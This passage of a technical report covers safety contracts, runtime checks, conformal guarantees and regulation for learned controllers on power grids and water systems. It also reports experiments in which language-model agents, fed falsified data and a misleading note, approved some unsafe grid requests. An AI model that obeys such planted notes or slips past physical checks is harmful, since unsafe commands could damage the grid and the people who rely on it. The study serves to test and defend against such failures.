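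When false data hid the true voltage, a check with an AC model and standard tests for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia's alternative also reads up to four smart meters that do not depend on the corrupted data. It adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading y:

y + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose the estimated voltage is 1.030 pu, the meter reading is 1.045 pu and the predicted rise is 0.010 pu. The first check calculates 1.040 pu and approves the request, while the second calculates 1.055 pu and rejects it. Where possible, the second check also carries out part of the change first and compares the response with the prediction. The second check approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but it rejected 22% of the safe ones, all of which were within 1% of the limit. When the false data were designed specifically to get past this check, it approved 20% of the unsafe requests.

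Ordinary mistakes can also defeat it. If the records list a solar installation on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, the model predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place, and the program may also misinterpret the meter readings. With this error, the standard check approved 42% of the unsafe requests, and the check with independent meters approved 12%.

Unlike Rafy, Xia also tested three real language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Even without an enforced check, the models consulted the independent meters in 89% to 100% of runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data caused a violation. When the data included a misleading note, however, Haiku approved two unsafe requests and Sonnet approved one. The enforced check stopped all three.

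Xia then gave Haiku and Sonnet the check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, which rose from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, out of 164 unsafe cases each. These increases could be due to chance. Almost all the violations came from requests that the check had wrongly approved, mostly because of the wrong phase labels, and requiring the check cannot correct such errors. The requirement prevented all 72 violations by a simple program that never used the check voluntarily, but only by blocking every request, including the safe ones.

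### Grid agents with and without a check

Rafy surveyed published grid agents and found that the descriptions of three that can act, GAIA, PowerAgent and GridMind, include no explicit check of each command's physical effect. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) connects language models to solvers for optimal power flow and for studying equipment failures. Mylonas and colleagues found that the solvers validate GridMind's results, but they likewise found no description of a step that could block an action. They caution that a system may have a safeguard that its publication does not mention.

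Grid-Agent (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) has a physical check, although Rafy's comparison lists it as a sandbox run by a language model. Its planner proposes switching, battery use or load shedding to correct a violation. A second component uses a power flow solver to apply the plan to a copy of the network. A third either approves the changes or reverses them and has the planner produce a new plan. The paper presents the system as an exploration, not as ready for use.

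*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule that a language-model agent may give the operator a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and it passed an explicit check. If a check fails, the agent may retry a limited number of times and must then report failure instead of inventing a result. In one case study, an agent following this rule repaired 17 of 39 grid cases with equipment failures and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%.

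### Linking autonomy to checks

Telecom and IT operators face a similar question about how much an agent may do unsupervised. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a contract for each level of autonomy. It specifies the permitted tools, the evidence that the agent must collect, the checks that it cannot bypass, the rules for introducing and reversing changes, and limits on time, cost and risk. In simplified form, the levels are:

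| Level | What the agent may do | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search and summarise | Cite sources |
| Analyst | Also diagnose faults | Support conclusions with tool results; hand over to a human when uncertain |
| Planner with limited powers | Also propose changes and carry out approved types | Pass independent checks; introduce changes in stages; have a plan to reverse them |
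| Closed-loop controller | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, automatic reversal and regular audits |

This template has been proposed but is not established practice. Bilal and colleagues identified 13 systems tested on operational tasks: one read-only assistant, seven analysts and five planners with limited powers. None of the tests covered the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal, and no system demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance.

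A grid operator could adopt the same levels but could rely less on reversing changes. A telecom engineer can often restore a router's previous configuration, but closing a power line again does not undo a blackout caused by opening it. On a grid, more of the contract therefore has to be checked before the command is released.

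## What do the guarantees assume, and what happens when an assumption fails?

A check before release works on a model of the grid, and so does every proof described so far. Suppose the original water tank develops a leak of 10 m³/h. At a level of 1.5 m, the contract allows an inflow of 100 m³/h. If demand is 150 m³/h, the level an hour later is

1.5 + (100 − 150 − 10)/100 = 0.9 m

which is below the limit of 1 m. Demand was within its range, the controller met its postcondition, and the proof contains no mistake. The equation behind the proof simply has no term for a leak.

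### From the model to the plant

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin express the step from model to plant as a formula in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025). They write m for the model, x for material that engineers prepare in advance, such as training data, w for the real system and e for the conditions it meets in operation. The step is then

if (m, x) satisfies Ĝ, and (w, e, m, x) satisfies A, then (w, e) satisfies G

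Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, and G is the corresponding guarantee about the real system. A theorem prover or a network verifier can establish the first condition. The second condition also concerns the real system, so establishing it requires measurements and inspections.

The A in this formula covers more than the assumptions in the tank's contract, which only limit demand and the starting level. It also includes these:

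- The floor area is 100 m², and water leaves only through the outlet.
- The pump delivers the inflow that the controller sets.
- The level sensor is accurate.

Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if an observation could contradict it, so they leave out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably".

An engineer can often replace a strict assumption with a looser one at a known cost. If the sensor may be off by up to 5 cm, the true level could be 5 cm below or above the reading r. The permitted inflow, still subject to the pump's own limits, becomes

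255 − 100r ≤ u ≤ 545 − 100r

The controller's permitted range shrinks by 5 m³/h at each end, and the contract no longer depends on a perfect sensor. Raising the lower limit by 10 m³/h would likewise have covered the leak, but the engineer would have had to anticipate leaks.

### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems run by software. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each one or more labels. The labels for assumptions fall into four groups:

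| Group | What the assumptions concern | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, and how well it fits | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, and ready-made tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physical behaviour, starting states, limits of the equipment, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and learned perception | 8.5% |

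Only about 4% of all labels are for assumptions about neural networks. Two other labels in the same modelling group, for the model's form and its accuracy, account for 35.5% and 14.3%. The few explicit assumptions about neural networks typically concern training or limit how quickly the network's output can change. Most papers treat a network like any other mathematical function, so when one of their guarantees fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

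Assumptions about sensors are also rare, even where safety depends on good measurements. Li and colleagues cite Yang and Ozay as an exception. Yang and Ozay's safety proof requires that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which an operator can check by counting the missing measurements.

These shares describe how researchers write, and practice in industry may differ. Li and colleagues labelled the statements by hand and warn that some assumptions about sensors and networks may have been counted under the broad modelling label. Page limits may also have led researchers to leave out assumptions they had checked.

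### The Iberian blackout

Some of the most important assumptions concern other companies. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The total is about eight times the data-centre load that PJM lost in July 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting causes. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's view that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system".

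A transmission operator relies on other companies' power stations to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, a conventional generator's reactive power had to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. According to ENTSO-E, some generators fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

Even full compliance would have given the operator a weak assumption. Measured over a day, a 75% rule leaves six hours in which a generator may do something else. An operator who depends on generators at every moment needs an invariant with a deadline, for example

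G(V ≤ 420 ∨ F[0,5] a ≥ a_ref)

where V is the voltage in kilovolts, a is the reactive power that the generator absorbs and a_ref is the amount it owes. Whenever the voltage exceeds 420 kV, the generator then has five seconds to absorb its full share.

Wind and solar plants followed a different rule, which kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power. For example, if a solar plant producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 MVAr drops to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 MVAr, and the voltage rises. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the last minute or so before the collapse. As the rule prescribed, they also absorbed proportionally less reactive power.

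The operator also needed generators to stay connected while the voltage was high. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was 5 kV at most and sometimes zero. Some plants had set their protection to disconnect them below these limits. A transformer trip cut off 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57, another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW followed within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage further.

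Automatic load shedding then worked as designed in both countries, but its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. The cause in this case was high voltage, and shedding load may have made it worse, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

ENTSO-E's summary of the report does not list a learned controller among the causes. The equipment it lists either followed fixed settings or had to be switched by hand, like the substation reactors that absorb reactive power. A learned voltage controller would have depended on the same power stations, and a proof that assumed they absorb as much reactive power as the rules require would not have applied that day.

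The Spanish system operator's development plan for 2021 to 2026 included an invariant, which required a minimum number of synchronous generators, the large rotating machines of conventional power stations, to be in service at all times. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, reports that the number of large synchronous generators able to control voltage was the lowest in recent years. It says it is unclear whether the grid met the minimum on the day.

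### Contracts with a probability

A sensor that is accurate 99% of the time does not fit a contract that must hold in every case. ScenicProver, the tool from the first section that derives probabilities from simulated runs, can also combine the probabilities of several components. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

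For example, if the building keeps its contract with probability 99% and the feeder controller with probability 98%, both keep their contracts with probability at least 97%. In the worst case, the two never fail at the same time, so their failure probabilities of 1% and 2% add up. The rule allows for this worst case, so it holds even if the failures are correlated, for instance through a heat wave. It becomes useless for large systems, because 100 components that each keep their contracts with probability 99% give a lower bound of zero.

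Each probability also has a confidence level, and these levels multiply if the evidence for each contract is independent. Two results at 99.9% confidence then give a combined result at 99.8%.

Vin and colleagues get more out of limited testing by proving the contract under favourable conditions and testing it only under the others. Their first example is a car with automatic emergency braking that uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If the radar and laser readings are both accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reading is. According to the manufacturers' specifications, the radar and laser are both accurate in 35% of the simulated situations, so those situations need no testing.

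| System | Share covered by proof | Contract holds, testing only | Contract holds, proof and testing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with emergency braking | 35% | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 53% | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% | 99.9% |

The results in both columns are for eight hours of testing. For the car, the combined method gave a better result after 15 minutes than testing alone did after eight hours. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the car's proofs by hand, while the programming agent Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean verified both sets, so it would have caught any mistake by the agent.

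The sensor specifications in these examples are untested assumptions. Vin and colleagues also assumed a 99% probability that the car's brakes work as specified, so the result for the car could never exceed 99%.

Neither example comes from infrastructure, where such percentages would be too low. If each run represented an hour of grid operation, 99.81% would allow about 17 hours of failure a year. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in at most one hour every ten years, an operator would need about 262,000 simulated hours (30 years) without a failure.

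### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose a program predicts the tank's level throughout the next day. The operator runs it on 99 past days and records each day's largest gap between the predicted and actual levels. For 95% coverage, the operator sorts the 99 gaps and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.12 m. The level will stay within 0.12 m of the prediction throughout the next day with 95% probability.

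The reason is a matter of counting. If the next day is like the other 99, its gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 days. It is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old gaps if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95/100. In general, with n past runs and a coverage of 1 − α, the operator takes the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

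With 99 runs, the highest possible coverage is 99%, which the operator gets by taking the largest gap. Coverage of 99.9% needs at least 999 runs.

With this margin, a controller that keeps the predicted level between 1.12 and 4.88 m will keep the real level between 1 and 5 m with a probability of 95%. The argument doesn't depend on how the program makes its predictions, so it applies to a neural network of any size. A poor network produces a wider margin, but the coverage is still 95%.

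The 95% is an average over many possible sets of 99 days. For any one set, the true coverage could easily be 93% or 97%. The method also sets no limit on the gap on the remaining 5% of days, when the tank might be 2 cm outside its limits or empty.

Li and colleagues recommend stating the two sources of chance separately:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the collection of the data and Ω is the later operation of the system. For the drone, 1 − α is 99.81% and 1 − δ is 99.9%.

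### When operating conditions shift

The counting argument holds only if the next day is like the other 99. Li and colleagues call this the "no distribution shift" assumption and warn that users can no longer trust conformal guarantees once it is false.

Suppose the gap was at most 0.06 m on 80 of the 99 days. A heat wave then makes demand harder to predict and doubles every gap. The margin of 0.12 m now covers only about 80% of days, while the program still reports 95%.

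If the shift has a known limit, a weaker guarantee still holds. For example, if new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, the coverage is at least 92%. The operator can restore 95% by taking the 98th smallest gap instead of the 95th. But the 3-point limit is a new assumption, and past data offer little support for it in unprecedented weather.

The operator can also cause a shift by retraining the controller. The new controller may let the tank run closer to empty than the old one did, at levels where the program has never made predictions. The 99 old days then no longer represent the system, so the operator needs new calibration runs with the new controller.

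Results from simulation have the same weakness, because the engineer decides how often each condition occurs. Suppose a contract always holds in good weather and holds in 90% of runs in bad weather. If a tenth of the simulated runs have bad weather, the contract holds in 99% of runs overall. If bad weather occurs 40% of the time in operation, the figure is 96%.

The tank's original contract still holds under this kind of shift. Demand could be 150 m³/h every hour for a year, and the level would stay within its limits. However, the contract guarantees nothing outside the range it assumes, as in the fire hydrant example. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, stresses that universal and probabilistic guarantees are different claims, and that a probabilistic one needs a stated probability model and level of acceptable risk.

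### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can check assumptions as well as guarantees, even when it cannot measure the relevant quantity directly. The tank has no demand meter, but with an inflow of 100 m³/h and demand within its assumed range, the level can fall by at most 4.2 cm in five minutes. If the sensor shows a drop of 7 cm, some assumption is false, even allowing for an error of 1 cm in each reading. Demand may be too high, the tank may be leaking, or the pump may be delivering less than the reported flow. The operator cannot tell which from this check alone, but does learn that the guarantee no longer applies.

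Assumptions about probabilities take longer to check. If the conformal margin covers 95% of days, the level should fall outside it on about one day in 20. Four or more such days out of 20 would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, so the operator could set an alarm to go off at the fourth. If the coverage has dropped to 80%, this alarm has only a 59% chance of going off within the first 20 days.

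The Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe about 22 seconds after the transformer trip in Spain. An alarm at the first trip would have come too late for human operators to respond. The panel's recommendations, as Power Magazine lists them, therefore include checks during normal operation. Grid operators should verify generators' protection settings, follow up every unexpected disconnection and monitor reactive power reserves in real time.

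The operator also needs a plan for what the controller should do after an assumption fails. One option is a second contract with weaker assumptions and a weaker guarantee. If the monitor detects a demand above 150 m³/h, a fallback controller can run the pump at its maximum of 200 m³/h. The level then stops falling for any demand up to 200 m³/h, but pumping is more expensive. Researchers seldom provide a second contract. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only 4% of the labels for guarantees concerned recovery from faults or limited operation after them, compared with 27% for safety.

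### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple, who directs a research programme on the subject at the British agency ARIA, argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough for energy grids and that AI in such settings needs mathematical guarantees. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so even if each has a 99.99% probability of being safe, about ten a year will be unsafe.

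Proponents also value explicit models because people can audit them. An engineer can read the tank's equation, compare the assumed demand range with last year's records and ask why there is no term for leaks. After a failure, investigators can go through the model's assumptions to find the one that was false, whereas a learned controller that has only been tested comes with no list of assumptions to check.

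Critics object that no model of the physical world is accurate or complete enough to support a real proof. The Iberian blackout is good evidence for their view. Just before the collapse, 208 MW of small wind and solar units reduced their output or disconnected for reasons that the panel could not determine. Grid operators could neither monitor nor control most rooftop solar systems. A model built from the official rules the day before would have shown generators staying connected at voltages where some of them in fact disconnected, so a proof based on it could have been free of errors and still wrong about the grid.

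Proponents can reply that a proof needs bounds, not an exact model. The tank's contract needs only a range for demand, and engineers can also set ranges for line ratings, sensor errors and delays. Testing relies on assumptions too, since a simulation needs a model and a test on past data assumes that the future will resemble the past. Models can also answer practical questions. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. However, the panel had recordings of the event, which engineers don't have when they write a contract.

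Critics reply that bounds cover only the errors someone has thought of. If the assumptions omit a leak, no range for demand makes up for it, and the contracts for the building and its feeder failed because neither covered voltage. Wider bounds can also lead to a contract that no controller can meet, but overconfident bounds are no better, as Rafy's experiment with line ratings showed. Gopinath, who favours machine-checked proofs, concedes that a certificate covers only the properties written into the specification. Spain's load-shedding scheme met its specification, which did not cover a fast rise in voltage.

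Which side has the stronger case depends on the size of the system. A proof about a tank or a battery needs only a few assumptions, and the owner can check most of them by measurement and add a margin for the rest. A proof about voltage across a country would depend on the protection settings of thousands of generators owned by other companies, and in Spain many of those settings did not match the rules.

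## Where are such contracts in use, and what do laws and standards ask for?

Operators who use learned controllers today rely on fixed limits, automatic fallbacks and human supervision around the controller, not on proofs about the whole plant. Formal verification is used in practice, but mainly for conventional controllers.

### Learned control in operation

Data-centre cooling is the best-documented case. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), DeepMind described a system that controls the cooling equipment in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one predicted to use the least energy among those that satisfy a list of safety constraints. Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% within months.

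Google's operators wrote the constraints, and the system discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The local control system then checks each command against its own limits. If the learned controller breaks a constraint, conventional rules take over, and staff can switch to them at any time. The design combines two shields with a monitor and a fallback controller. But DeepMind did not publish the constraints as formulas or a proof that the conventional rules can always take over in time.

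Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later tested a similar approach at two other facilities. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they report savings of about 9% and 13%.

In ordinary buildings, a learned controller can replace the existing control loops, tune them, choose their set points, or work alongside an optimiser. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) argue that each role needs its own justification, because each gives the controller different powers and requires different models and safeguards. In the field installations they describe, the new controller runs on top of a standard building automation system. Temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly enough that the controller has several minutes to calculate between commands.

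A controller that only chooses set points is easy to restrict because the building system can clamp them, for example to between 20 and 24 °C. As with generator set points, clamping does not guarantee the result. The room may still reach 28 °C if the chiller fails.

Data centres can also adjust their computing load to help the grid. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by researchers from Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid, NVIDIA and Oracle, describes tests on a real 130 kW cluster of AI chips. The software cut power quickly, held it down for longer periods and adjusted it to the grid's carbon intensity, while preserving service for priority jobs. These results would be easy to write as postconditions, but this kind of scheduling does not require a learned controller.

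Grid operators have been more cautious. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a program that uses generative AI to analyse outage reports. Genie supports the staff who manage outages and does not switch lines itself.

None of these projects has published a formal contract with a proof for a learned controller in service. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project page from PSAL, a power-systems laboratory at the University of Oxford, says a lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to act together.

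### Conventional controllers with proofs

Programmable logic controllers suit formal verification much better than neural networks do. The controller reads its inputs, runs a short program, sets its outputs and repeats. Each cycle is therefore a command with a precondition and a postcondition, much like Hoare's examples.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed a tool called PLCverif to check these programs and has used it on its own safety systems. Engineers can fill in sentence patterns instead of writing temporal logic. In one pattern, if one condition is true at the end of a cycle, another must also be true at that point. For a water tank, the conditions could be "the level is above 4.9 m" and "the inlet valve is commanded to close". A model checker then searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule.

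The energy industry also uses this method. Since 2008, the Finnish research centre VTT has applied model checking to the control logic of safety systems for nuclear power plants, and has found design errors that other checks had missed. Proofs about the logic do not establish that a valve closes when the controller commands it to, which is why Garcia and colleagues added equations for the tanks in their study of a water treatment testbed.

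Verified software can also protect the computers around a controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme whose verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A verified core can keep a faulty program from interfering with others, but it cannot make a bad pump command safe.

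### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) budgeted £59 million for a programme to bring formal guarantees to learned controllers. Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" in the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that would admit an AI system only after checking a proof about its behaviour. Balancing electricity grids was one of four suggested demonstrations. The programme aimed for at least one organisation to use such a system in production.

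The proposed certificates had the form of a contract with a probability:

if A is true at time t₀, then B is true at time t₁ with a probability between l and u

For the water tank, A could be that the level is between 1 and 5 m at the start of a day, and B that it is between 1 and 5 m at the end. A certificate with l = 0.999 would mean that the probability of B is at least 99.9%.

Dalrymple also gave an example of a safety specification that compares the controller with doing nothing:

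P(someone is harmed with the controller, but would not have been harmed without its actions) < 10⁻⁴

This avoids blaming the controller for accidents it did not cause. On a grid, however, it would also excuse a controller that could have prevented a blackout but did nothing. An operator would need a separate guarantee that the controller acts when necessary.

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It funded nine research teams in the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the projects, SAGEflex, concerned batteries, heat pumps and other small devices at the edge of the grid. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives the project's dates as 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. The team planned to create test problems and a software platform for training controllers,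 then extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper method.

### What SAGEflex produced

PSAL Oxford lists two key outputs. One shows how AI data centres could help stabilise grid frequency by using reinforcement learning to set power caps for groups of chips. The other is a training method for large numbers of household devices. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested this method on a simulated 123-bus feeder.

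Researchers trained 1,000 neural networks, one per home, to control 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. Each network has only 16 hidden neurons and receives eight values, such as the local voltage, the electricity price and the device's state. The devices do not communicate during operation. During training, a model of the feeder calculates all the voltages, and the method penalises any outside 0.95 to 1.05 pu. Because the model's equations show how each device affects each voltage, the networks learn much faster than by trial and error alone. Training took 15 minutes on a single workstation.

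The results for one test day show what the penalty achieved:

| | Trained without voltage penalty | Trained with voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage (pu) | 1.0862 | 1.0595 |
| Largest violation (pu) | 0.0362 | 0.0095 |
| Total cost for the day | $4,452 | $4,724 |

The penalty cut the largest violation by about three quarters and raised the cost by 6%. Over 31 test days, the method still cost about 12% less than a baseline with idle batteries, constant room temperatures and generators at full power. But *GradMAP* treats the voltage limit as a training goal rather than an enforced invariant, and it has no verifier or shield that would rule out larger violations on other days.

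The networks are small enough that a verifier could probably check each one alone, but the voltage depends on all 1,000 of them and on the nonlinear power flow. An engineer could instead give each network a contract whose postcondition is a permitted power range for its home, calculated so that the ranges together keep the feeder within its limits. These ranges would be conservative, as in the example of the building and its feeder.

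### ARIA's change of direction

While SAGEflex was still running, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed, and moved that strand's £18 million into tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably appear without a dedicated team.

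The applications strand then turned towards cybersecurity. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, sets out what happened to the work on physical systems:

| Part of the programme | Decision |
|---|---|
| Existing first-phase application projects, such as SAGEflex | Continue to their scheduled end, with extensions under consideration for a few |
| Planned second-phase call for physical applications | Dropped |
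| Tools for modelling and proof | Kept and expanded |
| Cybersecurity applications | Eight new projects with £22 million |

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in the thesis of May 2026. It cites the faster progress of AI and the reduced chance of a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The thesis still gives grid balancing as an example of what the tools might eventually make possible, and it also lists water operations and power-electronics software as possible applications. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

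Some of the retained work is still relevant to learned controllers. ARIA funds theory projects on certificates for temporal logic and on a logic for verified machine learning. Komendantskaya, one of the developers of Vehicle, co-leads the second. The cybersecurity work could also help support a contract's assumptions. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections, including those used by power grids and water systems. Such a firewall could help show that only approved commands reach the equipment, which is an assumption of Rafy's proof for TwinGridShield, but it would not show that those commands are safe.

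### Rules as of late 2026

None of the main rules for infrastructure requires a formal proof for every learned controller. They differ in what they require instead:

| Document | Formal proof | Other evidence | Where a contract could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Not required | Risk management, tests, technical documentation, logs, human oversight | Test criteria, documented limits, conditions for a safe stop |
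| IEC 61508, on functional safety | Recommended or highly recommended at higher safety levels | Tests, reviews, documentation | Safety requirements and their verification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Not required | Guidance on choosing properties and methods | Stating the properties that a learned component must have |
| US and partner agencies' guidance on operational technology | Not required | Tests, monitoring, human oversight, fallback plans | Limits at which the fallback takes over |
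| NERC reliability standards | Not required | Operating limits, certified operators, records | Operating limits with deadlines |

The AI Act and NERC's standards are law where they apply. IEC 61508 becomes binding when a regulator, an industry standard or a purchase agreement requires it. The other two documents are advisory.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation with new deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for these infrastructure systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

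Many learned controllers may fall outside the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by preventing or limiting physical harm. Systems that only improve cost or efficiency do not count. The operator must also be a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same software can be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

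Suppose a learned controller fills a water tank when electricity is cheap, and a separate level switch stops the pump before the tank overflows. The controller's main role is then to save money, so it would probably not be high-risk under the draft. If the controller had to prevent the overflow, it would probably be high-risk. A proven, independent shield or fallback could therefore affect the controller's legal classification as well as the plant's safety.

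The boundary is less clear for advice to operators. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. It excludes systems that detect anomalies for a human operator to check, and systems that forecast grid imbalances, though it says a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

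According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act's rules only if its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An operator who retrains a controller would therefore have to consider whether the new version is a significant design change. A proof that the new version refines the old contract could help with that, although the Act does not define such changes in terms of contracts.

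The Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance. A contract can state such a threshold exactly, along with the conditions under which it applies. The Act also requires that people be able to stop the system in a safe state. For a plant without a safe resting state, such as the water tank, the stop procedure would have to hand control to a fallback controller.

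In most cases, the provider of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance without an outside body. Technical standards should make this easier, because a system that conforms to the official ones is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A provider who proves a contract today therefore has no official standard for judging how much the proof counts.

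### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how reliable they must be. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

Testing alone cannot show that a controller meets the higher levels. By the calculation used for a grid controller in the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that a controller meets the limit for level 1 would take about 34 years of operation without a failure, and level 4 would take about 34,000 years. The software part of the 2010 edition therefore relies largely on development methods. It recommends formal proof at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4, where developers must justify leaving it out.

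The same edition advises against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above, but it does not ban learned controllers from a plant. An engineer can assign the safety function to conventional equipment and let the learned controller optimise within that equipment's limits, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Independence is hard to demonstrate if they share a sensor whose failure could disable both.

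ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses AI more directly. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods provide enough assurance. A small pump-control network with a verified postcondition has a much stronger case for the second class than a language-model agent that may issue any command. The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that helps engineers develop one. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements.

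### Operational technology and grid reliability

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, meaning the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, justify its use, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

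Contracts could make this advice easier to apply by specifying details that "keep a human in the loop" leaves out, such as which commands need approval and how long the operator has to respond. For example, a contract can require approval before every breaker command and name the fallback that acts if no answer arrives within 30 seconds. An infrastructure operator could write these conditions into a purchase agreement, so that the supplier must show that the controller meets them before delivery.

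Grid reliability rules mostly limit the state of the grid and apply whatever kind of controller the operator uses. NERC's standards, for example, define limits whose violation could start a cascade of outages. The operator may exceed such a limit only for a set time T, which can be at most 30 minutes. In STL this is

G F[0,T] (flow ≤ limit)

A momentary recovery satisfies this formula, as it does the first version of the frequency recovery rule, so an engineer who uses the formula to train or shield a controller should add a minimum recovery time.

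The EU regulation that defines the grid's normal state also requires operators to simulate each failure on an agreed list and assess whether the grid would remain within its limits. A contract could require a learned controller to leave the grid able to withstand every failure on that list. NERC requires certified staff in the control room for real-time reliability tasks. A proof about a learned controller would not remove that requirement, but staff could use the proof to see under which conditions they may rely on the controller.
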